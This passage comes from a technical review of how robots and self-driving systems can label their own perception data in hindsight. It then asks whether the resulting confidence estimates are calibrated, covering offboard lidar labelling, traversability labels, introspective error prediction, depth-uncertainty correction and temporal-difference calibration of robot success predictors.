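| Argoverse → nuScenes | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

In the first row, most of the gain comes from self-training and only about two points from the playback. The third row is better evidence for the method, because the sensors are the same in both places and self-training produced no gain. When You and colleagues added the steps one at a time for the move from Argoverse to KITTI, smoothing, resizing and filling gaps left the long-range score at about 28, and extending the tracks raised it to 31. So the benefit at long range comes from carrying labels to frames where the detector had missed the car. Playback did worse than self-training in three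 of the four cases with nuScenes as the target, but those results are weak evidence because even a detector trained on nuScenes' own labels scored only 3.5 at this distance. In example scenes, both kinds of retraining also added some false detections.

The resolver in this method is the same detector at another time, combined with an assumption about how cars move. A car that the detector misses at every distance never starts a track, so it never produces a label.

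### Labelling with the whole recording

A company with a data centre can use a larger system as the resolver. Qi, Zhou and colleagues built one at Waymo, described in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021). It detects and tracks objects, then collects every lidar point that fell on each object during a recording of about 20 seconds. For a parked car, it merges the points from all frames and fits a single box. For a moving car, it fits a box to each frame, using the points from two frames on either side and the car's path over a much longer stretch.

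To measure how much later frames help, Qi and colleagues trained versions of both models that could use only the current and past frames. They counted a box as correct if the volume it shared with the reference box was at least 70% of their combined volume. For parked cars, 82.3% of boxes were correct with the whole recording and 77.6% without later frames. For moving cars, the figures were 85.7% and 84.3%. With a stricter threshold of 80%, the gaps grew to about eight percentage points for parked cars and three for moving ones.

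Much of the advantage for parked cars seems to come from having one good view. A version that used the lidar points from only one frame, but could take its starting box from the best moment in the whole recording, scored 78.1%, slightly better than the version with all the past frames. When the car with the sensors is still approaching a parked car, its best view usually comes later.

The automatic labels match the dataset's published labels about as well as new human labels do. Qi and colleagues tested this on five recordings, for which experienced labellers made three new sets of labels. When a box had to overlap the published one by at least 70% to count as correct, the average precision was 86.5 for people and 85.4 for the system. At 80%, people were further ahead, mostly because the system misjudged heights. The system was slightly better at that threshold when boxes were compared only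 from above. The new human-drawn boxes overlapped the published ones by only 81% on average.

*DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) improved the tracking and the fitting of boxes, and scored 90.2 on the same five recordings. Ma and colleagues present it as the first such system to beat the average human labeller. Its score was higher, but that doesn't establish that its labels are closer to the truth, because people also made the published labels it was scored against. Ma and colleagues say the new human labels were made from single frames and the published ones from several, which would put the new labellers at a disadvantage. Their system also learned from other published labels in the same dataset, so it could have picked up that dataset's conventions. Average precision requires a confidence for each box, which people don't supply, so the researchers used the number of lidar points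 in the box instead.

For risk estimates, the more important result in the same work is that the automatic labels miss a larger share of objects with few lidar points. The published labels for the training recordings contain 300,000 boxes around pedestrians with fewer than five lidar points, most of whom are presumably far away or partly hidden. The automatic labels include an acceptable match for only 160,000 of these boxes, compared with 1.29 million of the 1.54 million boxes around pedestrians with more points. For vehicles with few points, they include an acceptable match for only 170,000 of 500,000 boxes.

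A detector trained only on the automatic labels nevertheless got a higher average precision for pedestrians than one trained on human labels (78.6 against 77.5). Ma and colleagues suggest that it raises fewer false alarms because its training left out many of the hardest cases. That may be good for average precision, which depends only on the order in which a detector ranks its boxes. It is bad for a stated probability. With a miss rate of 47% and no false alarms, a system would learn to give an 11% chance to a distant shape that really has a 20% chance of being a pedestrian. (The real effect may be smaller, as some of the missing boxes may be pedestrians whom the system did label, but with a badly fitting box.)

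### When the match is wrong

All these methods can attach a correct observation to the wrong earlier judgment. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels really belong to some other, random case, and that hazards make up a share *b* of all cases. A system trained on the labels then learns

learned risk = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eb*.

If one label in ten is attached to the wrong observation and 5% of observations are hazards, a true risk of 80% appears as 72.5%, and a true risk of 0.1% appears as about 0.6%. Mismatches pull every estimate towards the average and, like a resolver's false alarms, proportionally distort the smallest risks most.

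Movement is one cause of wrong labels. Near-to-far labelling assumes that the scene stays still between the image and the robot's arrival. If a person stands in the way and then walks off, the robot finds free ground and labels the earlier image "clear". Playback avoids this by tracking the person, but it relies on steady motion, and the cars and people that brake or turn suddenly are often the ones that matter for safety. Qi and colleagues found that simply aligning a moving car's lidar points across several frames gave slightly worse boxes than leaving them unaligned.

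Labels can also be wrong because the robot's estimate of its own position drifts. If the estimated heading is wrong by one degree, a spot 30 m ahead ends up half a metre to the side. A drifted label usually comes from a neighbouring spot, so most of the errors are at the edges of obstacles rather than spread randomly. Sensor positions drift a little even on Waymo's well-equipped cars, so Qi and colleagues had to let a parked car appear to move by up to a metre before treating it as moving.

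Tracks can also break or swap identities. When two pedestrians cross paths, the tracker may continue each one's track with the other person. Ma and colleagues counted a vehicle as fully tracked if a single track contained at least 80% of its boxes, each with a good fit. A standard tracker fully tracked 24% of vehicles, and their own fully tracked 40%. Refining the boxes raised their tracker's figure to 58%, so poor fit explains part of the shortfall. They also describe false boxes at the start or end of an otherwise real track. Refinement can raise the confidence of such a box because the rest of the track looks convincing.

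Identity swaps have little effect on average precision. When Qi and colleagues replaced their tracker with one that used the true identities, average precision for vehicles rose only from 84.5 to 85.8. A swap in the middle of a track leaves each box in a sensible place, but every estimate from before the swap is scored against the wrong person. Qi and colleagues used human labels to keep tracks with swapped identities out of their training data, but a car that labels its own recordings has no human labels to compare against.

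### The robot's own passage as the label

Off-road robots need to know whether they can cross the ground ahead, which researchers call traversability. A robot can label ground by crossing it, but researchers have defined the label in different ways. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions in earlier work. Wellhausen and colleagues labelled the points where a legged robot had safely put its feet. A system called BADGR counted ground as good if the robot drove over it without hitting anything. Another system, Wild Visual Navigation, extends the label to all ground that looks like ground the robot has already crossed.

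In a meadow with a rock hidden in the grass, labels from footholds cover a few points and leave the rest unknown. Labels from collisions cover the strip that the robot drove along, and the rock only if the robot hits it. Labels from visual similarity mark the whole meadow as safe, including the rock. A 90% chance of being traversable therefore refers to a different event in each case, so calibration under one definition doesn't establish calibration under the others. The labels also depend on the robot. As Bonilla and colleagues note, a robot that can crush a bush will label bushes as traversable, and a smaller robot trained on those labels will get stuck.

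Other work from 2026 uses measurements as labels instead of a yes or no. Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, record five quantities each time a robot's foot touches the ground, including how far the foot slipped and how much energy the step took. They match the step to the most recent image from before the foot came down, which must be at most five seconds old and show the same 5 cm square of ground. This matching is demanding because if the position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance walked, the label is a whole square off after five metres. They also weight each measurement by its reliability, so a slip estimated from very few readings counts for less.

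Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, compare the readings from a robot's joints and motion sensors with those from five minutes on a smooth reference surface. More similar readings give a higher traversability score, and the researchers use odometry to project the scores onto the camera images. Their data cover two robots and 11 kinds of terrain. The score lies between 0 and 1 but isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with a frequency until someone defines an event, such as the robot getting stuck.

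In Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, the later information is a map. For each moment of about four hours of driving by an expert, they build a map from everything the vehicle sensed before and after, leaving out any ground that it never observed from within 10 m. A network learns to predict this map from what was visible at the time. It also learns from the route and speed that the driver chose, which shows what the driver preferred but not what would have happened elsewhere. (Ground that drivers and robots avoid causes a bias of its own.)

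Bonilla and colleagues trained three models on the same recorded drives of an all-terrain vehicle, each with a different way of labelling. The first way labelled as traversable only the strip that the wheels covered in the next two seconds, and took counterexamples from outside it. The second extended the label to any object or surface that overlapped the strip by at least 5%, such as a whole dirt road, and treated only the sky as certainly not traversable. The third extended it to groups of similar-looking image patches. A fourth model learned from about 3,000 images labelled by people. All four models then steered a smaller wheeled robot along the same route on the same day, for about 1.1 km each.

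| Source of labels | Time driving autonomously | Interventions | AUC on human-labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven strip only | 87.5% | 8 | 0.639 |
| Extended by object or surface | 99.0% | 3 | 0.956 |
| Extended by similar patches | 97.7% | 3 | 0.948 |
| People | 96.3% | 7 | 0.985 |

The driven strip gave a poor result because its counterexamples came from ground beside the strip, much of which the vehicle could have crossed just as well. The advantage over human labels is less certain, because a difference of three interventions versus seven on a single route could be luck.

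### Better predictions, untested probabilities

Most of this work improves predictions without testing whether the probabilities are calibrated. AUC and average precision would stay the same if a system halved all its probabilities. The probabilities may still be good. Nava and colleagues at least trained their network on the Brier score, which rewards calibrated probabilities.

Driving trials test calibration only indirectly, at best. Triest and colleagues let their vehicle plan for the pessimistic end of its predicted costs instead of the average. It then avoided some traffic cones that the version planning with average costs had tried to drive through. The training data contained no cones. The predicted uncertainty was evidently useful there, but a planner can benefit even from uncertainty estimates that are all twice too large. Bricarello and colleagues come closer to testing calibration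 because they accept an update to their model only if it improves the logarithmic score on recent steps held back from training, without making it much worse on older ones. That score penalises misplaced confidence, but it combines calibration and accuracy in one number.

The results of Bonilla and colleagues suggest that calibration may differ a lot between labelling methods. Their two extended methods rank ground almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.948. But when the researchers counted everything above 50% as traversable, the overlap with the human labels was 0.75 for the method based on objects and surfaces and only 0.42 for the one based on similar patches. A 50% estimate apparently means something different in each model, even though both learned from the same drives. Some researchers therefore use such labels to train a separate model to predict when and by how much a robot's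 perception is wrong.

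## Do robots trained this way know how wrong their perception is?

A model of this kind takes the same raw data as the robot's perception software and predicts how wrong the software's answer will be. If a depth program estimates that a wall is 5 m away, the model uses the image of the wall to estimate the chance that the true distance is much shorter or longer. Rabiee and Biswas call this introspective perception. The model doesn't need access to the software's inner workings, so engineers can add it to software that doesn't estimate its own uncertainty.

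### From a score per image to a score per region

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) was an early test of the idea, on a drone that flew through a forest with one forward-facing camera. The drone's software built a depth map from the video and judged which of 78 candidate paths, each 5 m long, would end in a collision. To get labels, the team recorded other flights with a stereo pair mounted beside the camera. The label for each image was the share of paths that the single-camera software judged correctly, with the stereo data as the reference. A neural network learned to predict a failure score from the image and the motion between frames. When the score passed 0.5, the drone moved sideways or up and down for about three seconds to get better images. With these warnings, it flew more than 1,000 m on average before a pilot had to step in.

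The learned score was also better at identifying bad depth maps than the variance that the depth software calculated. Daftry and colleagues suggest that a measure built into the software covers only some of the ways that software can fail.

A single score per image doesn't show which part to distrust, so *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) divides each image into overlapping patches of 100 by 100 pixels. For each patch, its model predicts whether the robot's stereo vision will report an obstacle that isn't there, miss one that is, or get it right. The labels came from a Kinect, a depth camera mounted on the same robot, over 1.4 km of driving. The model's accuracy, averaged over the types of result, was about 90%, and it rose above 96% when the researchers dropped the 30% of cases the model was least certain about. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect, so they could collect outdoor labels only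 in weak sunlight. The model therefore had few examples from bright sun, where glare might well confuse a camera.

In both projects, the resolver is a different system with a better sensor that takes its measurement at the same moment. The general method Rabiee and Biswas published in 2023 adds the robot's own later estimate as a second source of labels.

### The robot's own hindsight

They use hindsight for visual mapping, in which a robot works out its own path and a map of its surroundings from camera images. The software picks out distinctive points in each image and finds them again in later ones. It uses the way the points shift to calculate where the camera went and where each point lies in space. Some points are misleading, such as the corner of the robot's own shadow, which is sharp and easy to find again but moves with the robot.

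As more images arrive, the software recalculates the camera's path and the positions of the points together. The training program projects each recalculated point into an image and uses its distance from where the software had located it as the error label. A network then learns to predict how large the error would be for a point found in each part of a new image.

The derivation treats the later estimate as equal to the true state, not just as more accurate than the earlier one, so the labels miss any error the two estimates share. If most of the points in a scene lay on the moving shadow, the recalculated path would follow the shadow, and the points on it would look reliable while the fixed ones looked wrong. To guard against bad paths, Rabiee and Biswas check that the camera's recalculated movement agrees with the movement estimated from lidar. The later judgment comes from the same system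 as the earlier one, but a different system is used to check it, so the results don't show that hindsight alone would be enough.

The mapping software uses the predicted errors to give unreliable points less influence. The table compares it with the original software, ORB-SLAM. The first two datasets are public, and the researchers collected the other two to include glare, shadows and reflections.

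| Test data | Position error, original | Position error, with predicted errors | Distance between failures, original | Distance between failures, with predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 0.77% | 0.77% | no failures | no failures |
| EuRoC (more rapid turning) | 5.64% | 4.74% | not reported | not reported |
| Simulated city | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |
| Robot on a campus | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |

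The predicted errors made no difference on KITTI, where the original software already worked well, and helped most in difficult scenes. The table probably understates the benefit, because position error is measured only on stretches where the software kept track of its position. The original lost track more often, so more of its hardest stretches were excluded. But on two of the simulated drives, the new version failed more often, because it rejected unreliable points on the asphalt during fast turns and couldn't find enough others to replace them.

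In simulation, where the true errors were known, the network ranked points by reliability much better than chance. The researchers never tested its calibration, which would have meant checking whether a predicted error of two pixels matched an actual error of two pixels.

### Ensembles and dropout

Engineers can estimate a network's uncertainty without a second model. They can train several copies of the network from different starting points and treat the copies' disagreement as uncertainty (an ensemble), or run one network several times with random parts switched off (dropout). Rabiee and Biswas compared their own method with a three-copy ensemble and three runs of dropout on GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from two cameras. They ran the tests in a simulator, so the resolver was the true depth, and they counted any pixel whose depth was off by more than 1 m as a failure.

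The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method catches more failures and raises fewer false alarms. The familiar city is the one used for training, but the test routes there were new.

| Method | F1, familiar city | F1, new neighbourhood | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 0.687 | 0.652 | 17 ms | 17 MB |
| Ensemble, tuned | 0.720 | 0.720 | 245 ms | 222 MB |
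| Dropout, tuned | 0.626 | 0.672 | 245 ms | 222 MB |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.616 | 0.488 | as above | as above |
| Dropout, untuned | 0.494 | 0.488 | as above | as above |

The ensemble predicted failures best, and it did as well in the new neighbourhood as in the familiar city. The second model lost some accuracy in the new neighbourhood and fell behind dropout too. However, it is about 15 times faster and needs far less memory, which matters on a robot with a small computer.

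The last two rows show the risk of using disagreement without labels. Untuned, the ensemble and dropout were both overconfident, and dropout predicted almost no failures. They became useful only after the researchers used data with known depths to adjust one parameter, the assumed spread of each network's own predictions. So all three methods needed labels, although the ensemble and dropout needed them only to set that parameter.

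The second model had the best logarithmic score in the familiar city, and in the new neighbourhood only an ensemble of three such models beat it. That score depends on the probabilities themselves, so these results could be evidence of better calibration, but they are hard to interpret because the published values are negative, which is impossible for a logarithmic penalty on yes-or-no failures.

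Both models receive the same image, so they might fail on the same cases. Rabiee and Biswas reply that the second model has an easier task, because recognising that an image is too dark to judge depth is easier than judging depth in the dark. This argument is convincing when the image lacks information, but less convincing when the image is clear and shows a kind of object absent from both models' training data, because such an image may not look difficult.

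### Choosing a route

A robot that can predict its own errors can avoid the places where it would make them. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with a map of places and the stretches between them. Each stretch has an expected travel time and a probability of failure. As the robot drives, one model picks out image patches likely to cause depth errors. Two other networks use those patches to predict whether the robot will crash or get stuck, and the planner weighs that risk against the time a detour would take. The first model learned from a depth camera. The other two learned from records of real and simulated failures, so the outcome itself determined whether a prediction was correct.

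The researchers compared this planner with one that only counts past failures on each stretch. In a maze, the new planner completed all 11 tasks and the counting planner completed 73% of them. On the floor of a large building, the new planner completed all 20 tasks and the counting planner completed 80%. In simulation, the new planner completed 97 of 100 tasks and the counting planner completed 83. The counting planner has to fail in a place before it learns to avoid it, whereas the new one can often recognise a reflective floor or a blank wall from the camera image.

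This approach seems to work in new places because it predicts perception errors first. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a network to predict navigation failures directly from whole images. It did about as well in its training environment but much worse in a new one. Depth errors are common, but crashes are too rare for a network to learn from them which details in an image matter.

The planner's probabilities are probably too extreme, however, because of the way it combines evidence from repeated trips:

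new odds = old odds × (odds from the latest images ÷ starting odds).

Suppose a stretch starts with a 1% chance of failure, and the images from the first trip suggest 70%, so the planner's estimate becomes 70%. If the images from the second trip also suggest 70%, the estimate jumps to 99.8%, because the planner treats the two trips as independent evidence. The 99.8% isn't a calibrated probability, since the same camera is passing the same glass door both times. The robot may still choose the right route, because it would avoid the stretch at 70% as well.

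### When the stated error is too small

Some depth networks output an uncertainty for each pixel's depth, as a standard deviation in metres. Many of these networks are self-supervised, meaning they learn depth by reconstructing one camera view from another, without measured distances. This training never compares the predicted uncertainty with a real depth error. Researchers usually check only whether pixels with higher predicted uncertainty have larger errors, not whether the uncertainty matches the size of those errors.

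Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, also checked whether the stated uncertainty was the right size. On KITTI, the MonoProb network's typical error was 1.94 times its stated uncertainty. If the errors were bell-shaped, a range meant to contain the true depth 95% of the time would contain it only about 69% of the time. The other uncertainty estimates they tested were also wrong, by factors between 0.6 and 6, so no single correction would suit them all.

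Their method, MonoCal, first finds a correction for each network without any measured distances. It uses 326 images for which a second camera recorded the same scene, and calculates depth from each pair by matching the two views. For each pixel it takes the gap between this stereo depth and the network's depth, and divides it by the stated uncertainty. The median of these ratios, divided by 0.6745, is the constant by which to multiply every stated uncertainty. (In a bell curve, half of all errors are smaller than 0.6745 standard deviations.)

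For 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates on KITTI, this constant was within a factor of 1.08 of the one calculated from lidar. On test drives not used to measure the constant, MonoProb's errors were 0.96 times its stated uncertainty with this constant and 0.90 times with the lidar constant. The resolver here is a different system with more information, rather than a later view. Even if it is wrong about some pixels, the constant is correct as long as the typical gap between the network and the stereo depth is as large as the network's typical real error.

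That condition depends on the quality of the stereo depth. Agreement with the lidar constant was weaker on two other driving datasets, and on one of them the stereo matching method makes three times as many errors as on KITTI. A third dataset, nuScenes, has no stereo pairs. With the constant from KITTI, MonoProb's errors there were still 1.4 times the stated uncertainty. Kim and Huang leave measuring the constant without a second sensor to future work. A car's own estimate from closer up could replace the second sensor, but the same network would make both estimates, and if their errors were correlated, the constant would be too small.

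The test also leaves out one kind of error that matters for braking. As is standard for these networks, the researchers rescaled each depth image so its median matched the reference. If a network made a whole street look 10% further away than it was, the rescaling would remove the mistake before anyone measured it.

### Near and far pixels

Multiplying the uncertainty by one constant can't correct it at every distance. In the nearest part of the scene, MonoProb's errors were about three times its estimated uncertainty, but at middle distances the ratio was much lower. Suppose the uncertainty is 10 cm for a nearby object with a typical error of 30 cm, and 1 m for a more distant object with a typical error of 1.5 m. Tripling both corrects the first but raises the second to 3 m, twice the typical error. A smaller constant would leave the first too low. Even the constant calculated from lidar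 left MonoProb's uncertainty too low for the nearest objects, which a car has the least time to avoid.

The second part of MonoCal therefore retrains the uncertainty. The network learns to predict how far its depth *μ* will differ from the depth *d* given by another self-supervised network of a different design. Its stated uncertainty *σ* receives the penalty

(*μ* − *d*)² / 2*σ*² + ln *σ*.

This is the logarithmic score for a bell curve, apart from an added constant. The first term grows when *σ* is too small and the second grows when it is too large, so the average penalty is lowest when *σ* matches the typical disagreement for similar pixels. The second network affects only the uncertainty, not the depth. After training, the program multiplies the new uncertainties by a constant derived from stereo pairs, as before.

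In the nearest part of the scene, the ratio of error to uncertainty fell to 0.96. Across 20 ranges of distance, the average deviation that remained after applying the best possible constant fell from 19% to 5%. The method also worked on two of three other networks. The third network's uncertainties were already fairly even, and retraining didn't make them more even across distances.

The retraining still depends on the stereo constant because the two self-supervised networks share errors and agree with each other more than either agrees with lidar. Their disagreement therefore understates the error, and before it was multiplied by the constant, the retrained uncertainty was further from the right size than MonoProb's original one. The disagreement shows which pixels are less certain than others, and the stereo pairs show how large the uncertainty should be overall. If both networks misjudge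 the same surface in the same way, its uncertainty remains too low compared with the rest of the image, even after multiplying by the constant.

Disagreement is still a reasonable training target despite shared error. When Kim and Huang trained the uncertainty on lidar distances instead, the results were less even, both across distances and between confident and uncertain pixels. They got their best overall result by using one imperfect reference for the pattern of uncertainty and another for its size.

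### The probability that nothing is there

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence. Calibration research mostly works with those boxes. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (Küppers, 2023) examines detectors' uncertainty about what a detected object is, where it is and how large it is, and finds that common detectors tend to be miscalibrated on all three. Where a detector draws no box, it gives no probability that it missed an object, so there is nothing to calibrate. A self-driving car needs that probability when it is about to cross a stretch of road that looks empty.

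To estimate the chance that a region is empty, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, train a network to predict how densely object centres are scattered over the image. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of centres, Λ, and the model puts the chance of finding none at e^(−Λ). If Λ is 0.01, for example, the region has a 99% chance of being empty. This method avoids multiplying the probabilities from software that labels every pixel, which would treat the pixels as independent even though one pedestrian covers many of them at once. If each of the 1,000 pixels in a region has a 99.9% chance of being road, multiplying gives only a 37% chance that the whole region is road.

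They tested this on street scenes from German cities by placing 50 random boxes on each image and comparing the stated chances with human annotations. For boxes of 1,000 pixels, the expected calibration error was between 0.002 and 0.003, depending on the network. Multiplying pixel probabilities gave errors between 0.06 and 0.22. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the pixel method predicted whether a box contained only road, while the new one predicted whether it contained no object centre.

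The error is also low partly because a small box rarely contains an object centre. When Riedlinger and colleagues multiplied the scores of two standard detectors in the same way, the calibration error was 0.99, which is possible only if at least 99% of the boxes were empty. A model that gave every box a 99% chance of being empty would therefore have had an error of 0.01 or less. The new model does better than that, and its predicted probabilities stay close to the observed frequencies over most of the range. But an error of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points is large compared with an average risk of less than 1%.

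A region that contains no object's centre can still be filled by part of a lorry. The researchers therefore tested a second version, which predicts whether a region overlaps any object's bounding box. This is closer to what a driver needs to know, but the calibration error was much higher, between 0.07 and 0.11 for boxes of the same size. In both versions, "empty" means free of the annotated classes, which in the street scenes were vehicles and people, so a region containing only a fallen tree would count as empty.

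In *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View*, Kängsepp and Kull (2022) asked how likely a car is to have missed a pedestrian in the 10 by 20 m area directly ahead. Their software divides the ground into squares half a metre wide and gives each one a probability of being occupied. They removed the squares belonging to pedestrians the software had already detected, added up the remaining probabilities, and divided by five, the number of squares a pedestrian typically covers.

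The calibration error of this estimate was 0.011. Correcting the probability of each square made the squares better calibrated but raised the error for the whole area to 0.069. One likely reason is that small errors add up across the area's 800 squares. If each probability is too high by only 0.0004, the total after dividing by five is too high by 0.064. Directly correcting the estimate for the area lowered the error to 0.003. Calibrating each square evidently doesn't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the area, so engineers have to test the probability that the planner will use.

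Even the figure of 0.003 is weak evidence, because the 4,096 test frames contained only 30 undetected pedestrians in the area ahead. A system that always put the chance at zero would have had an error of about 0.007, which is better than the uncorrected estimate. The labels here also came from human annotations. A car could collect many more labels by driving on and recording whether anyone turned out to be there, but its record would still leave out any pedestrian it never detected.

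## Can each confidence be trained on the one that follows it?

A robot that stacks blocks may estimate its chance of success fifty times before the task ends. Engineers can train all fifty estimates on the final result, as Hathidara did with a language model agent. They can also train each estimate on the robot's own next estimate, and only the last on the result. The second method is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards.

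### One run or a hundred

Suppose a robot reached situation B in 100 recorded runs and failed in 10 of them. Only one of the 100 runs passed through situation A first, and it failed. Outcome training therefore gives A a risk of 100%. Temporal-difference training gives B a risk of 10%, and gives A the same risk because A led to B.

The 10% is usually the better estimate because it uses all 100 runs. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, give the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page that all lead to the same checkout page. Few visitors click through and few of those buy, so estimating each version's sale rate from its own sales would take very many visitors. Temporal-difference learning instead multiplies each version's click rate by the checkout page's sale rate, which the shop can estimate using everyone who reaches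 checkout from any of the 100 versions.

Cheikhi and Russo also prove that, with enough data, the ratio of temporal-difference learning's mean squared error to that of outcome training equals a weighted average over later situations. The average is of the share of visits to each later situation that came through the situation being estimated. If A always leads to B and 1% of the runs that reach B come through A, the ratio for A is 0.01. If all of them come through A, the ratio is 1 and the two methods give the same answer.

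The benefit is larger still for comparisons, such as the one a robot makes when choosing between two actions. In a simulation with five possible situations at each of about 120 steps, temporal-difference learning had about a fifth of the squared error when estimating the value of one starting situation, and as little as a hundredth when estimating the difference between two. The estimates for the two starting situations rely on the same figures for any later situations that both can reach, so errors in those figures cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

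Temporal-difference learning also produces labels sooner. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that outcome training has to wait until a run ends, while the next prediction is available one step later.

### When the next situation hides the danger

The 10% is wrong if A showed something important that B doesn't. Suppose the robot's damaged gripper is visible in A but out of view in B. Of 1,000 runs that reach B, 50 come through A, and 45 of those fail. Of the other 950, 55 fail. B's overall risk is still 10%, so temporal-difference training gives A 10%, although its true risk is 90%. More data won't help, because A's label comes from B, where the gripper is out of view. Training on outcomes would give A the correct estimate of 90%.

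The problem goes away if the software records the damage. "B with a damaged gripper" then becomes a separate situation with a 90% risk, and A gets the right label. But the robot now has only 50 runs from which to learn that risk, instead of 1,000. Cheikhi and Russo point out that a system that records everything loses the benefit of temporal-difference learning altogether. They leave open how much a system should record.

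Engineers can look for hidden information by training with both methods and comparing the results. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) do this with a standard parameter, λ, that mixes the two kinds of label. The label is the next prediction at λ = 0 and the outcome at λ = 1. At λ = 0.8, with three predictions still to come, the predictions get weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the outcome gets 0.512. They prove that the estimates for two values of λ are identical if the current situation contains everything relevant from the past. In a broad class of problems where it doesn't, the estimates almost always differ.

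In the gripper example, the two estimates for A differ by 80 percentage points. But they differed by 90 points in the first example, where nothing was hidden and the robot had seen A only once. A gap is therefore evidence of hidden information only when there are enough runs to rule out chance. Allen and colleagues also trained agents with memory to reduce the gap, which encourages them to remember what matters. These agents often performed significantly better than agents with ordinary memory, and never worse.

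### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to four vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the paper's method, TDQC, a small second network estimates throughout the run how likely the task is to succeed. This second network takes as input either the vision-language-action model's internal features or the probabilities that model gives to its possible actions.

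Those action probabilities can't serve as the confidence. For example, a controller may give nearly equal probabilities to opening and closing an empty gripper when neither choice affects the task. The second network therefore has to learn from runs labelled as successes or failures.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues evaluate it with a sequential Brier score. For each step *t*, this is the average over runs of

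(confidence at step *t* − final outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They prove that the best possible score comes from stating the expected final reward, given everything seen so far. Reinforcement learning calls this expected reward the value function. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is the probability of success. The proof is essentially the one that makes the ordinary Brier score proper, but the result lets engineers use any method for learning value functions to calibrate confidence. The probability refers to what will happen if the same controller carries on to the end.

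For a recorded run of *T* steps, TDQC minimises

sum over *t* < *T* of [*f*(*h*ₜ) − *f*⁻(*h*ₜ₊₁)]² + [*f*(*h*_T) − *y*]²,

where *hₜ* is the history up to step *t*, *y* is the outcome and *f* is the network in training. *f*⁻ is an older copy of the same network, known as a target network. Training changes only *f*, and every so often the program replaces the copy with the current version. Without the copy, every update would change the labels along with the predictions. Holding the copy fixed also keeps an update from closing the gap by moving the later prediction towards the earlier one. Information about the outcome enters at the last step and spreads backwards, as each newer copy supplies better labels for the step before.

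The table shows Brier scores for a recurrent detector, which has a memory of earlier steps, on tasks it had not seen in training. The scores are averages over 21 random divisions of the tasks. LIBERO is a simulator, and WidowX and Franka are real robot arms. The last column gives the approximate score for always predicting the controller's average success rate.

| Controller and test | Outcome training | Temporal-difference training | Constant forecast |
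|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.25 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.09 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.15 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.24 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.25 |

Temporal-difference training gave a better score in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the score worsened from 0.148 to 0.163, a small change compared with the variation between divisions of the tasks, which had standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.060. On the Franka arm, the outcome-trained detector did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and the temporal-difference detector did better. The two real arms also provide the cleanest evidence, because the runs on each real task all had the same length. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so a long run there is itself a sign of failure.

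UniVLA succeeds in 91% of runs, so always forecasting a 91% chance of success would do about as well as the improved detector, which makes the improvement less impressive. One likely reason the detector doesn't do much better is that the researchers gave rare failures extra weight in training, which teaches a network to give an average run about a 50% chance of success. The new detector was also slightly worse at ranking UniVLA's failed runs above its successful ones (its AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.64), so its lower Brier score probably comes from better calibration alone.

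The comparison also favours TDQC in two ways. The researchers chose its settings to get the best Brier score, but chose the outcome-trained detector's settings to get the best ranking. They trained TDQC on squared error, which the Brier score measures, and the other detector on the logarithmic score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these choices rather than from learning from the next prediction. A detector without memory gained much less, at most 0.027, and got slightly worse on the WidowX arm. A third detector, which used only action probabilities, improved in all five tests where the researchers could run it.

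The learned confidence did not carry over to a different robot. A predictor trained on OpenVLA's runs in LIBERO scored 0.413 on the WidowX arm, much worse than always saying 50%. Within the simulator, the learned confidence was useful for choosing actions. When the program sampled ten actions at each step and picked the one with the highest predicted success, OpenVLA completed 55% of its runs on three unseen tasks, compared with 50% with a predictor trained on outcomes and about 42% with no predictor.

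### Labels that contain the answer

A network can memorise its training data, and temporal-difference learning then spreads the resulting error to earlier steps. Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of success in a certain scene, but the only recorded run there succeeded. A large network may memorise the scene and output 80% near the end of that run. That 80% becomes the training label for the previous step, so the estimate there is based on one lucky result, when the method is meant to supply an average over many runs.

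*Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han et al., 2026) addresses this with a system called Judgment-in-the-Loop. The system uses world action models, which are robot controllers that both choose actions and predict how the scene will change. Before each short sequence of movements, an added component estimates the chance that the controller will complete the task. If the estimate is too low, a slower agent built on GPT-6 Astra takes over.

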